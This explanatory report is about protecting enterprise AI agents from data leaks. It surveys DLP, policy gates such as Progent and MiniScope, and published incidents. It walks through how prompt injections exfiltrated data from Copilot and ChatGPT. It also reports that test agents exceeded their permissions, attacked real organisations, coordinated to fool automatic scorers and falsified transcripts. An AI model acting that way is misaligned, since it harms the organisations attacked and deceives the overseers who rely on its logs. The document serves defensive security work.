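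An agent also sends confidential data outside the company as part of its normal operation. If query_invoices returns bank details, the harness sends them to an outside model provider in its next call, over an encrypted connection the company has approved. A DLP rule that blocked bank details on this connection would stop the agent from working. But if the administrator exempts the connection, DLP cannot catch a leak through it.

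Employees already send sensitive and non-sensitive data to AI tools over the same connections. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse* cites records from Cyberhaven, a data-protection software vendor, in which 34.8% of the data that workers submitted to AI tools was sensitive. The figure depends on Cyberhaven's own definition of sensitive, but it indicates that banning sensitive data from AI tools would interrupt a lot of ordinary work.

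### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, that let an outsider steal data by sending an email. It shows that data can leave through an approved channel even when the assistant has no tool for sending messages. Aim Labs, the research group that discovered the vulnerability, described it in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is a later academic account.

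The attacker's email contained instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were meant for the recipient. When an employee later asked Copilot a business question, Copilot searched the company's data and might retrieve the email along with internal documents. If the model followed the instructions, it put sensitive information into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program loaded the image automatically, which sent the information out without a click.

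Microsoft had restricted which sites Copilot's page could load images from. The researchers got around this by using a Microsoft Teams service that was on the permitted list and would fetch content from other sites. The employee's computer therefore contacted only Microsoft, whose service made the request to the attacker's server.

According to Ravia, anything Copilot had collected for the model could leak, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had retrieved from the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams conversations. A leak did not require access beyond the employee's own permissions.

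Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, which required no action from customers, and that public disclosure followed on 11 June. Microsoft reportedly also added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some situations, and began removing certain links and images from incoming content. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft still rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

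Ravia states that, as far as Aim Labs knows, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, though Aim sold protection against such attacks. Ravia's account does not discuss DLP, so what follows is inference. A DLP product that decrypted web traffic and inspected addresses might have recognised an account number being sent to the Teams service, but it would probably have missed a sentence about a planned merger. If a company had exempted Microsoft's domains from inspection, the product would have missed both.

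### Transfers between cloud services

A related attack, ShadowLeak, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and can connect to a user's Gmail account. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes an email with hidden instructions to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing it. Because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers, it could read the data from Google's servers and send it to the attacker's without any traffic through the user's browser, computer or company network. OpenAI received the report in June 2025 and fixed the flaw in early August. The attack was a demonstration and did not reveal any victims.

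A company can still monitor some transfers of this kind if the cloud provider offers its own inspection or shares its records, but DLP on the company's laptops and mail servers does not help. Neelakrishnan (2026) adds in *Why Your DLP Policies Fall Short* that many DLP policies concentrate on points of exit and may not capture what agents pass to one another inside a larger system. This is a practitioner's opinion without measurements, but El Yagoubi and colleagues measured such leaks. In their runs with several cooperating agents, 27.2% of the final answers and 68.8% of the messages between agents contained sensitive data that the task did not call for. By their strict standard, a message counts as a leak even if it stays inside the system, so the higher figure measures unnecessary exposure, not theft. This exposure matters most when one of the agents belongs to another company, or when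 logs of the messages are easier to read than the original records.

### The right text for the wrong person

A DLP rule that depends only on an email's text can't distinguish a correct reply from a leak when the wording is the same. For example, "We paid invoice 4471 in full on 2 October" is a correct reply to the supplier who issued the invoice, but it is a leak if sent to that supplier's competitor. Many products can also distinguish internal addresses from external ones, but here both recipients are external.

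To tell the emails apart, the software would need to know that the information came from one supplier's records and that the address belongs to another. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that when a company trains a model on its own documents, DLP likewise cannot determine whether an answer draws on data that the person asking is not allowed to see. For the supplier agent, the company could write a check that looks up the invoice number and compares the recipient with the supplier on file. That would work, but it requires business information that a general-purpose DLP product does not have.

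*Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which proposes a control system for agents on scientific supercomputers, accepts that DLP is effective when a leak can be recognized from its content, its protocol or a policy violation at a single boundary. It argues that with a hijacked agent, the important question is whether the agent should have read or sent anything at all. A DLP product that inspects an email after the agent has written it is too late to decide whether the agent should have read the data.

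### The arithmetic of false alarms

Making the rules stricter, or adding a language model to compare meaning, catches more leaks but also flags more harmless messages. Because leaks are rare, even a small false-positive rate can overwhelm reviewers. For example, a hypothetical company sends 100,000 messages a day, of which ten are leaks. If its DLP product catches 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages, reviewers receive about 500 false alerts a day and nine real ones.

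- True alerts: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- False alerts: 99,990 × 0.005 ≈ 500
- Share of alerts that are real: 9 ÷ 509 ≈ 1.8%

Reviewing these alerts at five minutes each takes about 42 hours, more than five people can do in a working day. If the product blocks messages instead of raising alerts, it stops about 500 harmless ones every day. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% would leave 59 alerts, 9 of them real, which two or three reviewers could check in a morning. An administrator can often reach that rate by raising a threshold, but an agent that sends its data in small pieces then stays below the threshold.

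Emails about invoices are likely to trigger many false alerts because they are full of numbers. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), about three quarters of what the Presidio software flagged in tutoring conversations was not personal data, largely because it classified mathematics as identifiers. Results may differ for an invoice mailbox, and a rule that uses check digits should do better, but a company would have to test its rules on its own mail to know. An agent that sends more messages than the clerks did would also trigger more false alerts, even if it leaked no more data.

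### DLP for prompts and tool calls

Some companies now apply DLP to the text that goes into a model. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway that connects a payments company's applications to external model providers. For applications that handle sensitive data, the gateway checks each request with pattern rules and with a detection model that considers the surrounding words. Both run inside the company, so they check the data before it leaves. Each application has its own policy because tolerance for false positives varies. According to the paper, detection is probabilistic, its accuracy depends on the type of data, and the gateway reduces exposure without guaranteeing that nothing sensitive gets through. Checking requests to the model also does not cover an email that the supplier agent sends through the mail server.

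*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) replaces the usual rules with a language model. When a developer submits a prompt to a coding agent, the system first sends the prompt and a 106-line policy in plain English to a separate model. That model allows the prompt, blocks it or refers it for review. If the model doesn't answer within ten seconds or its answer is unusable, the system blocks the prompt. Anyone who can write the policy can change it without training a new classifier.

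On 927 test prompts, the system blocked 355 of the 368 sensitive ones (96.5%) and wrongly blocked 17 of the other 559 (3.0%). About 95% of its blocks were therefore correct, but only because 40% of the test prompts were sensitive. If ten of 100,000 messages were leaks, the same rates would produce roughly 10 true alerts and 3,000 false ones. The results also depend heavily on the model. With the same policy, three other models blocked between 64.1% and 89.7% of the sensitive prompts.

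Of the 13 misses, four contained confidential business information that was not marked as confidential, which label rules also miss. Five referred to a password or key without including it, for example by telling the agent to use one from the company's store of secrets. A check on the prompt would find no secret, and the agent may read the secret just after the check ends. Park and colleagues' system judges each prompt separately and does not inspect what tools return, so it would not examine the supplier's email with the hidden line.

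Park and colleagues evaluated their own system on prompts they had generated, so the test was not independent. They also did not test it against deliberate attacks, and they acknowledge that a motivated attacker might evade it. Neelakrishnan reports that security vendors are beginning to build DLP for agents and advises companies to inspect what an agent writes to other systems as well as its final answers. For the supplier agent, this would mean checking the arguments of send_mail and fetch_url before the harness runs them, when the text is complete and not yet encrypted.

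### Which of the supplier agent's leaks DLP would catch

Suppose the company has a conventional DLP product that inspects outgoing mail and triggers when it finds at least two hundred account numbers. The table shows the likely outcome for several leaks.

| Leak | What leaves | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows the hidden line and mails the whole list | At least two hundred account numbers in one email | Caught, if the numbers are in their usual form |
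| The agent mails the same list one supplier at a time | One account number per email | Missed at this threshold |
| The agent tells one supplier about another's fraud review | A reworded sentence from a confidential note | Missed by patterns, fingerprints and labels; a classifier might react |
| The agent confuses two suppliers with similar names | One supplier's payment history, in an ordinary reply | Missed |
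| The agent submits a supplier's old and new account numbers to a free checking service | Two account numbers in a web address | Missed, unless the company also inspects web addresses and lowers the threshold |

The company could easily set a stricter rule for the agent, which tells suppliers when the company will pay and seldom needs to mention a full account number. If the agent had its own mail account instead of sharing one with the finance clerks, an administrator could lower that mail account's threshold to a single account number without affecting anyone else. The stricter rule would stop the theft of the list even if it were sent one supplier at a time, as long as the account numbers kept their usual form. It would not stop the misdirected payment history, which looks just like the agent's usual replies.

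## What recent incidents show about where agents are caught

The supplier agent is hypothetical, but in the summer of 2026 two AI companies published detailed accounts of real agents that broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic's agents broke into three organisations that the company did not name. All of these agents were taking tests of hacking ability, so they behaved far more like intruders than an agent that answers questions about invoices would, and security tools had more to detect.

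### An alert that did not stop the test

In OpenAI's ExploitGym test, an agent has to write a working attack on an assigned program. The agents ran in sandboxes (isolated environments without direct internet access) and could install software from a shared internal package server. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

The agents had permission to attack their assigned targets and to fetch packages, but not to take over the package server. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in earlier training runs began leaving each other messages on that server in May. An internal team saw some of these messages around 26 May, along with unauthorised internet access. On 26 June, agents taking the hacking test gained administrator rights on the server.

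The next day, a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert because something was scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to the test and found the agents' message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The agents kept their access for eight more days. Late on 4 July, their activity made the server unavailable. After another alert on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account and took the server offline. When OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

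The monitoring tool was quick enough here, but the delay came from how people handled its alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Responders in this case were likely slow because they expect a hacking test to produce scans, which gave the alert an innocent explanation.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

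Agents got past the rebuilt server's restrictions and reached the internet on 8 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The three found that about 1,200 agents used a new message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks, and they were mainly looking for clues about how to fool the test's automatic scorer.

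From 11 July the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers, collected credentials and copied private code. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seem to relate to hacking tests, according to the account quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to a system that uses language models to sort security alerts and look for connections between them. The security vendor Anzenna, summarising a later timeline from Hugging Face, writes that the system combined several ambiguous signals into a coherent one but did not raise its priority, so nobody on call received it. noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, agrees that the priority was too low but says the signals were never properly combined. Hugging Face's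 disclosure supports Anzenna on whether the signals were combined.

Hugging Face has not said when the alert appeared, so the delay in responding is unknown. According to OpenAI's timeline, Hugging Face's servers first revealed internal data at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access, according to noze. The attack therefore lasted about 58 hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

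Cutting off the network was only part of what ended the attack. By the morning of 12 July, many of the test runs had finished, including those of every main coordinator Wijk and colleagues identified, and activity against Hugging Face had dropped sharply. An office agent runs every day, so a company cannot count on its activity ending this way.

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it could not identify the model responsible, and OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were involved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service, and the two companies realized that the agents were responsible. The agents had reached the internet twelve days earlier.

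### Five and a half hours inside OpenAI

An alert about a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems led the company to this discovery. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the monitoring tool flagged unusual requests to services that manage identities and permissions. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37.

Between those times, agents read 956 secrets from a store of passwords and keys, took full control of a server and created an administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, which put at risk a control that OpenAI relied on to detect agents.

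OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when monitoring of an agent's reasoning and actions finds something concerning. The staff it pages are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued despite the alert. Any false alarm that takes longer than half an hour to explain will therefore interrupt legitimate work.

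### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own hacking tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into real organisations.

Claude's task was to find a secret hidden on another machine in a fictional network. Anthropic told Claude that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where to look. Because of a misconfiguration, Claude could reach the internet. It had permission to attack what it found in the simulation, but not to attack real companies.

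- **A company's database.** In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised the system as real in all four runs, but it continued.
- **A malicious software package.** Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to reach more of its systems. PyPI's own security systems removed the package after about an hour.
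- **An internet-facing application.** An internal test model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company had no connection to the exercise.

The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. By the time it published its account, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. PyPI detected the package, but the detection did not lead anyone to the agent behind it. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

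### Detection times compared

| Incident | Permitted task | Who or what noticed | How long it took | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of OpenAI's package server | Attack an assigned program; install packages | A monitoring tool | One day to the first alert; nine days to the shutdown | Responders took the server offline after it had failed |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | Attack an assigned program | Hugging Face's alert system | Time of alert unpublished; the attack lasted about 58 hours | Many runs finished; Hugging Face cut off network access |
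| Attack on OpenAI's own systems | Attack an assigned program | A monitoring tool | Five and a half hours from the alert to the first stopped runs | Responders stopped the tests |
| Company's database | Find a secret in a simulated network | Anthropic's review | Found on 23–24 July; the earliest incidents date from April | Not stated |
| Malicious package | Find a secret in a simulated network | PyPI detected the package; Anthropic's review found the agent | About an hour for the package | PyPI removed the package |
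| Internet-facing application | Find a secret in a simulated network | Anthropic's review | Found on 23–24 July; the earliest incidents date from April | The model stopped itself |

The times in the table are not strictly comparable, because some run from the start of an attack and others from an alert. An automated system detected something in four of the six incidents. In the three at OpenAI and Hugging Face, the agents continued for hours or days while people were still deciding what the alert meant, or because they never received it. Better sensors alone would not have removed those delays.

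### Whether EDR or DLP was in place

None of the published accounts states whether an affected organisation used endpoint detection and response (EDR) or data-loss prevention (DLP), or what such a tool reported. OpenAI mentions only a "cybersecurity monitoring tool", which had sensors of some kind. According to noze, Hugging Face's signals came from analysis of running software and a central system that collects security logs, among other sources. Either company's tools may have included an EDR product, so none of the six incidents is evidence that EDR or DLP failed.

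Elastic, which sells endpoint and log-monitoring software, argues that its existing rules look for the kinds of behaviour recorded at Hugging Face. This is plausible, because EDR was built to catch credential theft and movement between machines. However, Elastic matched its rules to the attack afterwards, when the important steps were known. During the attack, defenders would have had to find those steps among thousands of failed attempts, and Hugging Face's experience suggests that even a correct alert may not get attention.

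The evidence about content inspection is also indirect. According to noze, the agents encoded much of what they stole, and a simple text search of the logs found only about a quarter of the secrets that investigators later recovered by reproducing the encoding. A DLP rule looking for recognisable passwords in outgoing traffic would have had the same problem. Anzenna therefore recommends watching for behaviour that can be detected without reading the content, such as a server's credentials being used from an outside address.

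Some preventive controls at Hugging Face worked. Anzenna lists a permission rule that blocked every attempt to change cloud resources and a database that accepted connections only from approved places. It concludes that the controls worked when they made an action impossible and failed when they required judgement. Its list only partly supports this, because one of the failures was a single credential that gave administrator access to several groups of servers, which the principle of least privilege would have forbidden.

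### Reading the agents' own records

Anthropic found its incidents by reading transcripts, which contain the model's tool calls and written reasoning. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. However, OpenAI was judging its own system after it knew what to look for, and it gave no false-positive rate.

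Such monitoring also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, so that a recorded command differed from the one that ran. The changes were small, and the agents' reasoning showed that they were meant to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors ultimately used. The two findings may concern different copies of the records, but neither account makes this clear. A company that relies on an agent's trajectory should have the harness record it somewhere the agent cannot write.

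### How far the cases generalise

These tests ran with reduced safeguards, and the models were asked to attack something, so the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary agents cause harm. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, using its product's harness and standing instructions could cut the tendency to attack outside systems more than 100-fold. Anthropic says its normal safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. Both are companies' claims about their own products.

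How the cases were found also affects the detection times. Anthropic searched old runs for unreported incidents, so it was bound to find some late. When a policy check stops an agent at its first forbidden call, a public report rarely follows, so controls that work are underrepresented. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. The problem therefore extends beyond these two companies' summer tests, but we can't calculate how often it occurs without knowing the total number of runs.

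None of the six incidents resembles the errors the supplier agent is most likely to make. The agents in those incidents scanned networks, took over accounts and, in one case, brought down a server. If the supplier agent sends a payment history to the wrong company, the first to notice may be the supplier that receives it.

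## A fixed policy check on every tool call

A policy gate could stop that misdirected payment history from leaving the company. The gate receives the complete tool call, including the recipient's address, and can check that address against the company's records before the harness sends anything.

### How the gate decides

Each time the model asks for a tool, the gate goes through the same steps:

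1. The harness extracts the tool's name and arguments from the model's text and passes them to the gate instead of running the tool.
2. The gate looks up which agent is making the call, for which user and in which task. It must take these facts from the harness or the login system, because a hijacked model can write anything about itself.
3. The gate selects the rules for that tool and tests their conditions against the arguments.
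4. If a rule forbids the call, the gate denies it, even if another rule allows it. If a rule requires approval, a person decides. If a rule allows the call, the harness runs the tool. If no rule matches, the gate denies the call.
5. After a denial, the harness tells the model the reason, so that the agent can try another way of finishing its task.

Denying a call when no rule matches it follows the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975. The fifth step lets the run continue after a denial. *A Policy-Aware Agent Loop with Cedar and OpenClaw* (2026) describes a gate of this kind for the OpenClaw assistant, in which the agent uses each refusal as feedback to make a new plan.

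*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited the default behaviour of three common toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools the model can call, but none checked each call again with its actual arguments. A developer who gives the supplier agent send_mail under such defaults has let it write to anyone.

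OAuth, the standard that lets a program use part of someone's account without the password, has a similar gap. It divides access into scopes, each permitting certain kinds of request. According to *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a scope can permit transfers in general but cannot express "transfer $100 to Bob". A proposed extension lets a scope contain values such as the amount and recipient, but every call then needs its own scope.

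### What a deterministic check guarantees

A gate is ordinary code that compares values, so the wording of an email cannot create an exception to its rules. The check is deterministic, so the same call always gets the same verdict if the policy and the facts about the run are the same. An engineer can therefore replay last month's calls against a new rule and list the ones it would have blocked. But, as NVIDIA says of its own approach, "Policy can still be wrong". If a rule lets the supplier agent write to any supplier on file, the gate will approve the misdirected payment history every time.

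NVIDIA's teams also want the check to sit below the harness, in the environment that runs it. Developers design many harnesses to be modified, and if an agent can change the harness, a check inside it is not guaranteed to work. This is a serious concern for a coding agent that can edit files, possibly including the harness's own settings, but less serious for the supplier agent, whose four tools cannot change any program.

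Some products add a statistical score of how suspicious an action looks. Under NVIDIA's rule, such a score may tighten the controls but never grant extra access, so an attacker who fools the score still faces the fixed rules.

### A policy for the supplier agent

The company could start a separate run for each incoming message and apply this policy:

```
When a message arrives:
    supplier = the supplier whose address on file sent it
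    contact  = that address on file
    If no supplier matches, give the message to a clerk and stop.

ALLOW  read_mail       if it is the message that started the run
ALLOW  query_invoices  if supplier_id = supplier
ALLOW  send_mail       if to = contact, with no cc or bcc
ASK    send_mail       if to = another address on file for supplier
ALLOW  fetch_url       if the site is on the list of couriers
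DENY   everything else
```

The harness sets the first two values with an ordinary database lookup, before the model reads anything. If an attacker forges a supplier's address, the reply still goes to the real supplier, as long as the harness ignores any separate reply address in the message.

| Call | Verdict |
|---|---|
| query_invoices for all suppliers, as the hidden line asks | Deny |
| send_mail to the outside address in the hidden line | Deny |
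| query_invoices for another supplier with a similar name | Deny |
| fetch_url to a free checking service, with account numbers in the address | Deny |
| send_mail to the supplier's accountant, whose address is on file | Ask |
| send_mail to Hartmann, explaining that payments are on hold over suspected fraud | Allow |

The first four calls include those that endpoint sensors and data-loss prevention were likely to miss. The gate doesn't need to detect an attack or sensitive text to stop them, because it has the sender's identity and the company's list of suppliers.

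The last call does harm even though every argument satisfies the policy. Suppose the invoice database contains the note about the fraud review, and Hartmann writes to ask why its payment is late. The agent looks up Hartmann's own record and emails a truthful answer to the right address, and so warns a suspected fraudster that it is under review. One fix is to stop query_invoices from returning the note.

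*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, treats the data a tool returns as a separate level of least privilege, alongside the tools an agent can find, the need for a tool at the current step, the arguments, and the authority passed to a sub-agent. The survey argues that tests of a gate should measure false denials, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks it prevents.

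The policy has drawbacks even in this small example. An agent that worked through the whole mailbox in one run would have no single permitted recipient, so the company must split the work into separate runs. A clerk must also handle every message from an unknown address.

### Cedar, Open Policy Agent and the SANS guidance

Companies can write such rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. As Xebia's *cedar policies for amazon bedrock agentcore gateway* explains, each policy permits or forbids an action by someone on some resource, and it can add conditions on the call's arguments or the user's attributes. With invented names, and without the condition on copies, the send_mail rule would look like this:

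```
permit (principal == Agent::"supplier-mail",
        action == Action::"send_mail",
        resource)
when { context.to == context.contact };
```

AWS sells a gateway that applies Cedar policies to the calls between an agent and its remote tools. Once an administrator attaches a policy, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits. But an administrator can easily undo this default by writing a broad rule. In an insurance example in HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the first rule permits every tool on the gateway, and a second forbids policyholders from using one of them. The second rule overrides the first because forbidding rules take precedence in Cedar. However, any tool the company adds later will be open to every user until somebody writes a rule restricting it.

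Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine that is also open source, can make the same kind of decision. Rittenhouse of AWS and Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, name both systems in guidance for companies that already run agents. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, they and three AWS colleagues consider denying tool calls by default the most important design pattern for securing agents.

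The guidance also recommends restricting each database query to data the user may read, before any result reaches the model. A company should avoid giving one agent all three of the following: access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating with outsiders. The supplier agent has all three and needs them to do its job, so its policy has to compensate for the risk of combining them. In emergencies, the guidance calls for automatic containment by revoking credentials, blocking outgoing traffic, disabling tools and restricting data.

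One recommendation is to let low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high. If that confidence comes from a model, the rule conflicts with NVIDIA's principle that scores should only reduce authority. AWS also has a commercial interest in Cedar. Help Net Security reports no test of the recommended design, but researchers have tested similar gates.

### Progent

Writing a policy by hand is practical when an agent has one job. But an agent working as an office assistant may get a different task every few minutes, so *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the rules for each task.

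A Progent rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when their arguments meet given conditions. The conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is on a list, or match a text pattern. Each rule also sets whether a refusal ends the run, leaves the decision to the user, or sends the model an explanation. Progent checks forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. The list turns out to require reading recent messages and posting a summary on the chat service Slack, so a model proposes a wider policy. But one of those messages contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider, which may trick the model into proposing a rule that permits this too.

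Progent handles such proposals with a solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The solver searches for a call that P′ would allow and P would not. If no such call exists, Progent applies the new policy automatically. Otherwise the proposal is an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink or stay the same:

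A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. It holds even if an attacker controls what the model proposes, but it does not guarantee that the first policy was right or that the person who approves an expansion chooses well.

Shi and colleagues evaluated Progent mainly on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases set in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments. The attacker's instructions appear where an agent would normally find outside text, such as the body of an email. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), ordinary code then checks the state of the environment, such as whether money moved, to determine whether the attack succeeded.

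With GPT-4o as both the agent and the author of the rules, the results were:

| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, without updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. A simpler defence, which removed irrelevant tools but did not check arguments, stopped fewer attacks, and the agent completed fewer tasks with it. This comparison supports checking arguments as well as tool names.

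The headline result of 1.0% is not evidence for monotonic confinement, because Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in that setting to imitate a careless user, so the solver refused nothing. The low figure came from the model's ability to write tight rules for these tasks. The 0% result depends on their assumption that the reviewer recognises a malicious address. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so a reviewer would at least have few to consider.

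Shi and colleagues also left out two attacks that try to make the agent prefer a different legitimate hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel information can do this without an injection. Progent could not have stopped these attacks, because booking a hotel was part of the task.

On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. Rules the researchers wrote by hand stopped all the attacks.

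Attacks designed to defeat Progent, for example by telling the model to update the policy and allow all tools, raised the success rate only slightly on AgentDojo. However, the models tested were from 2024 and 2025. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4, one of the newer models, succeeded only 6.8% of the time without any defence, so Progent had far fewer to block, though it still cut the rate to 0.5%.

### MiniScope

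*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) bases its rules on the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail and Slack already publish, rather than having a model write them. The agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make, and MiniScope calculates the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan. The user then approves the new scopes once, for the session or permanently. MiniScope keeps the real credentials and checks each call against the approved scopes.

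Finding the smallest set takes some calculation because several scopes can permit the same call. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 available calls. MiniScope gives each scope *v* a cost, which is the number of calls it permits, and a variable *x* that is 1 if the scope is chosen and 0 if not. It then solves

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v)

subject to the condition that the chosen scopes cover every call in the plan.

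Suppose a plan needs calls *a* and *b*. One scope permits *a* and four other calls, another permits *b* and four different ones, and a third permits *a*, *b* and six others. MiniScope would choose the third scope, which gives the agent eight calls, because choosing the narrowest scope for each call would give it ten.

The number of calls is a rough measure of risk, since it counts reading a calendar the same as deleting one. Zhu and colleagues allow for other cost measures but, as *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out, do not discuss whether the best answer is unique. If two sets tie, the calculation does not favor either, even though one might permit deletion and the other only reading.

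Zhu and colleagues generated test requests for ten real applications and compared MiniScope with language models that chose the scopes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the smallest set of scopes for 70–83% of requests, and two open models did so for 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. Simulated Gmail users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

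Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions that connectors in ChatGPT and Claude requested with what their tools needed, and found six connectors that requested too much. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 calls when 32 would have been enough. The extra permissions included changing and deleting messages, although the connector was advertised as only reading them. The companies may have changed these permissions since the paper appeared in December 2025.

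MiniScope has no published attack success rate on AgentDojo, and its protection is coarser than Progent's. If injected text makes the agent try to delete an email when the user has approved only reading, MiniScope blocks the call. But once the supplier agent has permission to send mail, MiniScope does not restrict the recipient. Zhu and colleagues chose this level of detail because they expect users who face many detailed requests to approve them without reading them.

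### AgentSpec

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language for a wider range of systems, including household robots and self-driving cars. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a bank transfer might trigger a rule that checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user for approval. Unlike in Progent, an action that triggers no rule goes ahead, so forgetting a rule can let a harmful action through.

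The rules stopped over 90% of unsafe runs by a coding agent. They also stopped every hazardous task in a robot test, while the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The checks took milliseconds. But the researchers had written the rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the tests, so these results show that the language can express such rules. They are weak evidence of how well the rules would stop risks nobody described in advance.

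Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. In the robot test, 95.56% of the actions these rules stopped were hazardous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazards. The researchers did not test AgentSpec on AgentDojo, so its results cannot be compared directly with Progent's.

### A rerun on a newer model, and the problem of the shell

In one test on a 2026 model, attacks succeeded more often with Progent than without a defence. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent to agents that work through a shell and ran 200 combinations of attack and task for each model and defence. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 6.5% of cases without a defence (95% confidence interval 4–10%) and in 27.1% with the adapted Progent (22–33%). Progent also reduced completed tasks by 64–75% on three of the four models measured. GPT-4o-mini's completion rate, for example, fell from 54% to 17%.

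*INFUSE* limits these conclusions to its own adaptation. A gate only blocks calls, so it should not by itself help an attacker. The agent may have reacted badly to refusals, or the adaptation may have changed its behaviour in another way, but the figures do not show which. Given this result, a company cannot assume that Progent's AgentDojo figures will carry over to a coding agent with a shell.

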